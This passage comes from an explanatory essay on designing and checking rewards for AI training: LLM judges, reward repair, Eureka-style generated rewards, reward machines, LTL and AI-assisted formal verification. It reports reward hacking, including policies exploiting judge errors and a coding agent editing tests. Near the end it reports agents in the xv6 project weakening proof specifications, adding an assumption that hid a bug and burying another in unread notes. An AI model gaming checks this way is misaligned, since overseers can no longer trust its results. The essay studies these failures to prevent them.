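A stronger judge makes fewer of the mistakes that a policy can exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five judges with a panel of three leading models, and the judges wrongly accepted criteria in 4% to 37% of cases. The researchers then trained policies with a weak judge and a strong one, and measured how many of the criteria each policy had newly learned to satisfy were rejected by the whole panel. This share rose during training with the weak judge, from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. It stayed between 15% and 28% with the strong judge, with no upward trend.

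Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer had only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

Applying the rubric correctly did not make up for what it left out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on medical questions over the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

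The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. It is easier to list ten facts that belong in an answer than every way it could mislead someone. Hand-written rewards have a similar problem, since they cover only what the programmers thought of. The evidence is a correlation, because the researchers did not train with a rebalanced rubric to see whether the decline went away.

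### Whether a learned judge can withstand strong optimisation

Byrnes argues that a powerful optimiser can exploit any learned score. For example, a program that searches for the image a classifier scores highest will find one that looks like random static, unless the programmers add constraints. He expects that a resourceful person who practised for years at getting high scores from a judge model would become very good at manipulating it, or do something stranger. A powerful RL agent would have the same incentive.

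Carlsmith is more optimistic about what models understand. He points out that today's language models know what people's words mean and are very good at predicting what a person would do in a given situation. Strict rules can make their behaviour worse, because the rules leave out much of what the models already know about human practices. On this view, a judge can fill in most of what an English instruction leaves unsaid.

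The two claims are compatible because Carlsmith's is about whether models understand instructions and common sense, while Byrnes's is about whether a score stays accurate when another system searches for its errors. In the worked example, the judge understood 9,999 of 10,000 texts and still produced a terrible policy.

Results from Mahmoud and colleagues support Carlsmith's claim. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, and the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with one another. The panel also noticed the decline in quality when it judged without the rubric, which fits Carlsmith's point that explicit rules can lose part of what general judgement captures. But the researchers never trained a policy against the panel's general judgement, so it isn't clear how long that judgement would have stayed reliable.

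The way learned judges fail under pressure is evidence for Byrnes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that leading judge models accepted answers with no content, in one case up to 35% of the time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained small models against judges of similar strength, and over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps. In one run, the stories eventually became extremely long and switched between languages. Even when the researchers used a much stronger model's scores directly, the outputs collapsed into repetitive patterns after enough training, and they had to stop the training by hand.

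Most of these failures are milder than those Byrnes predicts for AGI. The trained models usually wrote padded or formulaic answers rather than gibberish. But they were small, trained only briefly, and often weaker than their judges, whereas Byrnes is concerned with an agent that can outthink its judge. Experiments in which the judge is stronger can't settle whether he is right about such an agent, although they do suggest that a strong judge is useful while it stays stronger than the model it trains.

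A KL penalty or similar constraint can keep the policy near familiar outputs, where the judge is more reliable. Byrnes objects that this also rules out the new ideas and unusual plans that people want from an AGI, so developers would be tempted to weaken the penalty. For a chatbot that summarises articles, the added reliability may be worth losing some originality.

### Refreshing the judge

Developers can also update the judge as the policy changes. Ye and Benton trained a policy until quality started to fall, then stopped, collected expert feedback on the policy's current outputs, and used it to improve the judge. They did this for short stories and for plans for AI alignment experiments. Using stronger language models as the experts, in place of people, let them measure how much quality they lost by consulting the experts less often.

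They measured success as a share of the improvement that a model gained from training directly on the expert's scores. For stories, an unimproved judge achieved 8% of it. Rewriting the judge's instructions raised this to as much as 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert reviews than direct training needed. Retraining the judge on the expert's full written feedback achieved around 80% with up to 20 times fewer reviews, and 100% with three times fewer. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores, without the explanations, was much easier to exploit.

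New instructions helped much less after the first revision. Once the policy had learned to exploit the judge, a better prompt rarely restored the judge's original accuracy, and what the policy had learned was also hard to undo. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar limit for reward models that developers retrain on new human feedback. Retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

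### Correcting a hand-written reward

A learned score doesn't have to replace the hand-written one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the programmers' function and learn a correction, g, which they add to it:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The method is called Preference-Based Reward Repair. The correction, g, starts at zero. In each round, the software trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its attempts with those of a reference policy, which might be an older system or an imitation of human behaviour. A person says which attempt in each pair is better, and the software updates g. Because the policy is trained to score highly, its attempts tend to reveal where the written reward is too high.

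The software chooses g by minimising three terms:

preference loss + λ₁ × (size of g on pairs ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (size of g on the better attempt in pairs ranked wrongly)

"Size" means the average of g², and "ranked" means ranked by the original written reward. The first term makes the repaired reward agree with people's choices. The second keeps the written reward unchanged where it already agrees with those choices. The third encourages the software to fix a wrong ranking by lowering the worse attempt's score instead of raising the better one's. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, so the software can eventually make other corrections if the data support them.

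In the ten-line coding reward, giving up scores 0.60 and the slow partial fix scores 0.55. If a person prefers the partial fix, the software could correct the ranking by subtracting 0.2 from the score for giving up. The honest fix already scores higher than the same fix with an edited test, so the second term discourages any change to those two scores.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks with known reward hacking:

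| Task | Fault in the written reward | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected |
| Dosing insulin | Gives priority to saving money | Sacrifices the patient's health |
| Controlling self-driving cars | Rewards average speed | Blocks a slip road so that other cars can't join the motorway |
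| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Never waters all the tomatoes |

Within the number of comparisons tested, the repaired rewards did at least as well as every alternative, including reward models learned from scratch, on all four tasks. After only two updates, they were well ahead on every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. Policies trained on the repaired rewards also beat the reference policies on all four tasks. In further tests, the method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy had random settings.

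Learning only a correction needs fewer comparisons because the written reward already contains much of what the programmers want. But the correction depends on where the comparisons come from. A concurrent method also learned a correction, but it compared the policy's attempts only with one another and did worse. Training with only the ordinary preference loss, instead of the special loss, was less stable, and the repaired rewards gave too much credit to the reference policy's mistakes.

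The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because a computer generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, so the simulated labellers had no shared habits like the one behind the copied summaries. The team ran each method only three times per task. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse, so the correction could still be over-optimised.

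The correction is a neural network, so nobody can read it line by line. Programmers can still read the written part, and they can list the attempts on which g is largest. If those attempts all involve giving up early, programmers may be able to replace most of the correction with one more line of code.

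## Having machines write and check reward code

A language model can write a reward function as an ordinary program that programmers can read, then revise it based on the results of training with it. Software can also prove that some reward code meets a specification, which is a more thorough check than any human reviewer can do.

### A loop that writes reward functions

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced a loop that many later systems build on:

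1. GPT-4, a language model, receives a task description in English and the environment's source code, without any existing reward code. It writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
2. The software trains a policy with every candidate that runs.
3. A separate success measure scores each policy.
4. The software keeps the best candidate and writes a summary of how the success measure and each term of the reward changed during training.
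5. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revised versions.

The researchers ran five rounds of 16 candidates from each of five fresh starts, for a total of 400 candidates per task. Testing this many was practical because their robots ran in a very fast simulator.

One published example is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object. The first draft had what was in effect a sign error, because it added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the score, which rewards the hand for staying away. GPT-4's revision corrected this by replacing the term with exp(−10d), where d is the distance. The new term is 1 when the hand touches the object and falls towards 0 as the hand moves away.

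Eureka's functions beat the human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a scale that compares both with the plain success measure. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the human functions, and the learning algorithm's settings suited those functions. Eureka made many more attempts than most people would, but revision also helped. Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first drafts, and on one group of tasks the average score fell by 28.6% when the summary left out details about individual terms.

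Eureka also improved on human-written reward functions when given them as a starting point. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. This fits the food-and-water study, where experts rated situations sensibly but still encoded the wrong task.

### Who supplies the success measure

The loop searches for the reward function that leads to the highest score on a success measure, which people still have to provide. In Eureka, the measure came with the tasks. For the 20 two-handed tasks, it was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

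A success measure is often easier to write than a reward function because it doesn't have to guide an untrained agent. But the search ignores anything the measure leaves out. If someone used the game score in CoastRunners as the success measure, the search would favour reward functions that taught the boat to circle more efficiently.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a success measure may not match what people want, and that many tasks don't have one. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to change, and this description replaced the automatic summary. Most of the 20 people who later compared videos preferred this runner to the one from the ordinary loop. It was slightly slower, but its gait was steadier and safer.

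Outside fast simulators, the number of training runs is another obstacle. A full *LEGO-RL* run took more than five days, so 400 of them in a row would take almost six years. For the same reason, Byrnes expects developers to write a brain-like AGI's reward function by hand.

### When generated rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats reward design as debugging rather than a large search. A language model writes one reward function, a policy trains on it for 500 episodes, and simple rules are used to detect signs of trouble. The language model can revise the function up to three times before a full run of 3,000 episodes.

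They tested this on nine grid-world tasks and four simulated robots, mostly with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for five of the grid tasks.

| Task | No added reward | Model's first draft | After revision | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
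| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, adding any of these rewards made the agent worse.

The first drafts had two common faults. Some gave the agent too many small rewards. One DoorKey function gave 0.02 points for every step forward, which could add up to 10 points over 500 steps, so the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Other drafts used the environment's interface incorrectly, for example by giving the wrong number for an action.

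The diagnostic rules are crude. If the average score is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the software warns the model of possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak. The prompt for a revision also lists common mistakes.

That list mattered a great deal. When the researchers gave the model only the numbers and asked for something better, the result on KeyCorridor was 11.5%. Restoring the list, without any diagnosis of the particular run, raised this to 70.7%. The full method reached 86.7%, which was not reliably better.

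In a stricter test, three models received the list and a complete description of the interface before writing their first drafts. Revision raised the average in five of six comparisons, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. First drafts by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, already succeeded 91.1% of the time on DoorKey and 84.2% on KeyCorridor, and its revised functions reached 99.9% on both. The loop may be less necessary when stronger models receive better instructions.

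The diagnosis failed on two robots that had to run or hop forwards, because these tasks have no finishing point. The software recorded a success rate of zero and an average score of around 2,000, so it warned of reward hacking every time. In response, the model removed reward terms that had been working. With the same total training, the hopping robot earned 882 points on its original reward and 525 with the loop. Wang and colleagues then replaced the success check with a check on whether the score was rising. The false warnings stopped, but the results did not clearly improve.

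### Writing the task as a formula or a diagram

A formal specification states a task in a notation with an exact meaning. One such notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what must happen over time with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard control tasks. Balancing a pole is "always up", driving a car to the top of a hill is "eventually at the goal", and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is "eventually always up".

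The coding agent's task could be written as:

always (no protected file has changed) and within 30 minutes (all tests pass)

An attempt either satisfies this formula or violates it, so nobody has to choose weights, but a partial fix gets no more credit than giving up.

Reward machines can give partial credit. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a small diagram of states. At each step, a labelling function reports which events have just happened, and these determine the machine's next state and the reward. In the paper's example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to a second state. Reaching the office from that state earns 1 point, while stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

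The machine's state works as a memory, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier. For example, giving the machine one state for each button the robot might have pressed last would solve the problem of the robot that has to press the same button in both rooms.

A reward machine for the coding agent might look like this:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | More tests pass than at the start | Partly fixed | 0.3 |
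| No progress | All tests pass | End | 1 |
| No progress | A protected file changes | End | −0.5 |
| No progress | The agent stops or 30 minutes pass | End | 0 |
| Partly fixed | All tests pass | End | 0.7 |
| Partly fixed | A protected file changes | End | −0.8 |
| Partly fixed | The agent stops or 30 minutes pass | End | 0 |

If several events happen at once, a change to a protected file takes priority, followed by all tests passing. There are only six routes through the machine, so a programmer can work out the total reward for each. An honest fix earns 1, a partial fix 0.3, giving up 0, and changing a protected file −0.5. The designers wanted this order, which the ten-line function does not produce.

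The machine has faults of its own. An agent that gets one more test to pass keeps the 0.3 points it earned even if it then breaks ten others. Detecting progress as it happens also requires running the tests after every change. If an agent makes 40 changes and each test run takes five minutes, testing takes 200 minutes instead of the five needed for a single run.

Reward machines also have a finite memory. A reward machine can subtract 0.5 points for every forbidden edit, or end the attempt after the third. But it can't subtract 1 point for the first edit, 2 for the second and so on without limit, because it would need a new state for each additional edit.

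The labels are often harder to get right than the diagram. Code can reliably detect a changed file, but an event such as "the fix introduces a security hole" is harder to detect. According to Masud and colleagues, researchers who train models to find and repair security flaws often have no reliable test to run, so they reward agreement with labelled examples. Errors in such labels would carry over to any reward machine that used them.

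### Goals without a deadline

Some formulas are easy to write but impossible to learn with a guarantee. Under a standard definition, learning succeeds if the learner finds a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a finite number of steps. Yang and colleagues proved that this is possible in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether an attempt has satisfied the formula. "All tests pass within 30 minutes" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the pit" do not.

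Their argument imagines an agent with two buttons. One leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, but each works only with probability p per press and otherwise does nothing. An agent that keeps pressing the right button is certain to reach the goal in the end. To find out which button is right, it has to see one of them work, and the chance of that in N presses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a million, 10,000 presses give the agent about a 1% chance of learning anything. If it learns nothing, it can only guess. More presses would help, but for any fixed number of presses, p could be so small that the agent would still probably learn nothing. Because the agent doesn't know p, it can't tell how many presses would be enough.

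Ordinary discounted rewards avoid this because they give little weight to the distant future. With γ at 0.99 and 1 point for reaching the goal, even pressing the right button is worth only about 0.0001 points, so a wrong guess loses almost no reward.

The coding agent has a time limit, so the theorem does not apply to it. Training on open-ended goals can still succeed, since extra knowledge about the environment, such as a minimum value for p, can restore the guarantee. The theorem does affect safety goals, which people naturally state with "never". Programmers can add a deadline or a discount, but that weakens the goal.

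### What a proof of reward code would establish

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program meets a formal specification on every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone tried. For the ten-line coding reward, programmers could try to prove that each additional forbidden edit lowers the score by exactly 0.5. The proof would fail if someone had flipped the sign on line 9. They could also try to prove that changing only the chain of thought never changes the score, which would rule out leaks like Anthropic's.

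However, a proof that the code computes "tests passed, minus 0.2 for time, minus 0.5 per forbidden edit" would succeed even though the function rewards giving up. To find that fault, somebody would have to specify that any honest attempt that gets more tests to pass must score higher than giving up. The proof would then fail, because an agent that uses all its time has to fix at least five of the eight failing tests to do so. The fault is that the original specification doesn't match the designers' intention, and a proof doesn't check for that.

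A proof also depends on assumptions about everything the code calls. Programmers could prove that the reward code sends the right text to a judge model and gives the model's answer the right weight, but not that the answer is correct.

Until recently, the labor required was enough to rule out this kind of checking for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that checking its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the effort at about 22 person-years. At half a day per line, the ten-line function would take one person a week, and a 2,000-line reward program would take four or five years.

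### How far AI has cut the cost

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. They finished in 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework, and spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud computers. Even if both worked eight hours every day, that is about 15 minutes of work per line, compared with half a day for seL4.

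The two projects proved different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The xv6 proof covers the compiled program and several processors running at once, but it shows only that the system never does anything forbidden. It doesn't show that the system will eventually respond, or that one program's secret data can't leak to another. A proof that the chain of thought never influences the score would be of this last kind, although for a much smaller program.

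Other projects report similar savings. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used AI agents to write and verify security software and estimates that supervising them cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, while a similar job had taken three specialists five months.

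Keeping a proof up to date has also become easier, which matters for reward code because programmers change it often. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for 26 new versions of the kernel. A typical update took two prompts and 35 minutes of the agents' time. The slowest took about 12 hours, because the specification had changed too.

The remaining work is mostly deciding what to prove. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, DeepMind's agents wrote 5.3 million lines to verify the compiled code of Signal's encryption library, but the team spent most of its effort on specifications. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes start-ups that hope to cut verification from years to hours or days, and also says that someone must first define how the software should behave.

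### More code than people can read

AI affects programmers' understanding of their code in two opposite ways. It can help by examining far more of the code than they can. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in code that its developers use for teaching, including a rare conflict between two programs that could lose track of disk space. Agents also helped by reviewing one another's work. After one agent had spent two days revising a flawed design, two others found problems it had missed. After about ten rounds of review, the first agent finished the proof in two hours.

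But agents also produce more than anyone reads. The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines, and the agents' design notes have another 165,000. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so people need to read only the statement being proved and the definitions it depends on. For the main theorem, excluding the standard model of the processor, those definitions take up 4,627 lines, about 70% of the length of the kernel.

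The agents sometimes made a proof easier by weakening what it proved. Early in the project, they changed specifications, occasionally so much that the specifications required nothing. One agent added an unproved assumption that hid a bug. Another theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. The researchers found out only when they asked whether the project was finished.

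A weakened specification is dangerous because the proof still succeeds. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can create a false sense of security. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that although AI has made proofs easier to produce, it has not by itself made them easier to trust. Some faults lie outside the specification. In Philipp's project, ordinary tests and human review found defects that the proof tool could not detect.

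Writing for the UK research agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) says that AI agents can produce more in an hour than a team of programmers once produced in months, while the ability to verify their output has not kept up. This claim is about software in general. It is harder to establish how much of the reward code at the leading laboratories is written by AI, but Opus 5's results on the grid tasks show that current models can write it.

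Even without machines writing it, there was already too much reward code for people to review. At ten minutes each, checking all the candidate tasks in *LEGO-RL* by hand would have taken one person about three working years. If AI also writes the tasks, their number can grow much faster than the number of reviewers.

AI review can make up some of the shortfall, but only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the writer. If one model writes the reward code, the tests and the specification, it can build the same misunderstanding into all of them. For the coding agent, the designers could rank the four worked attempts themselves and keep the ranking in a file that the model cannot edit. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a milder form of this separation, moving specifications and proofs into different files so that agents knew which files to leave alone.
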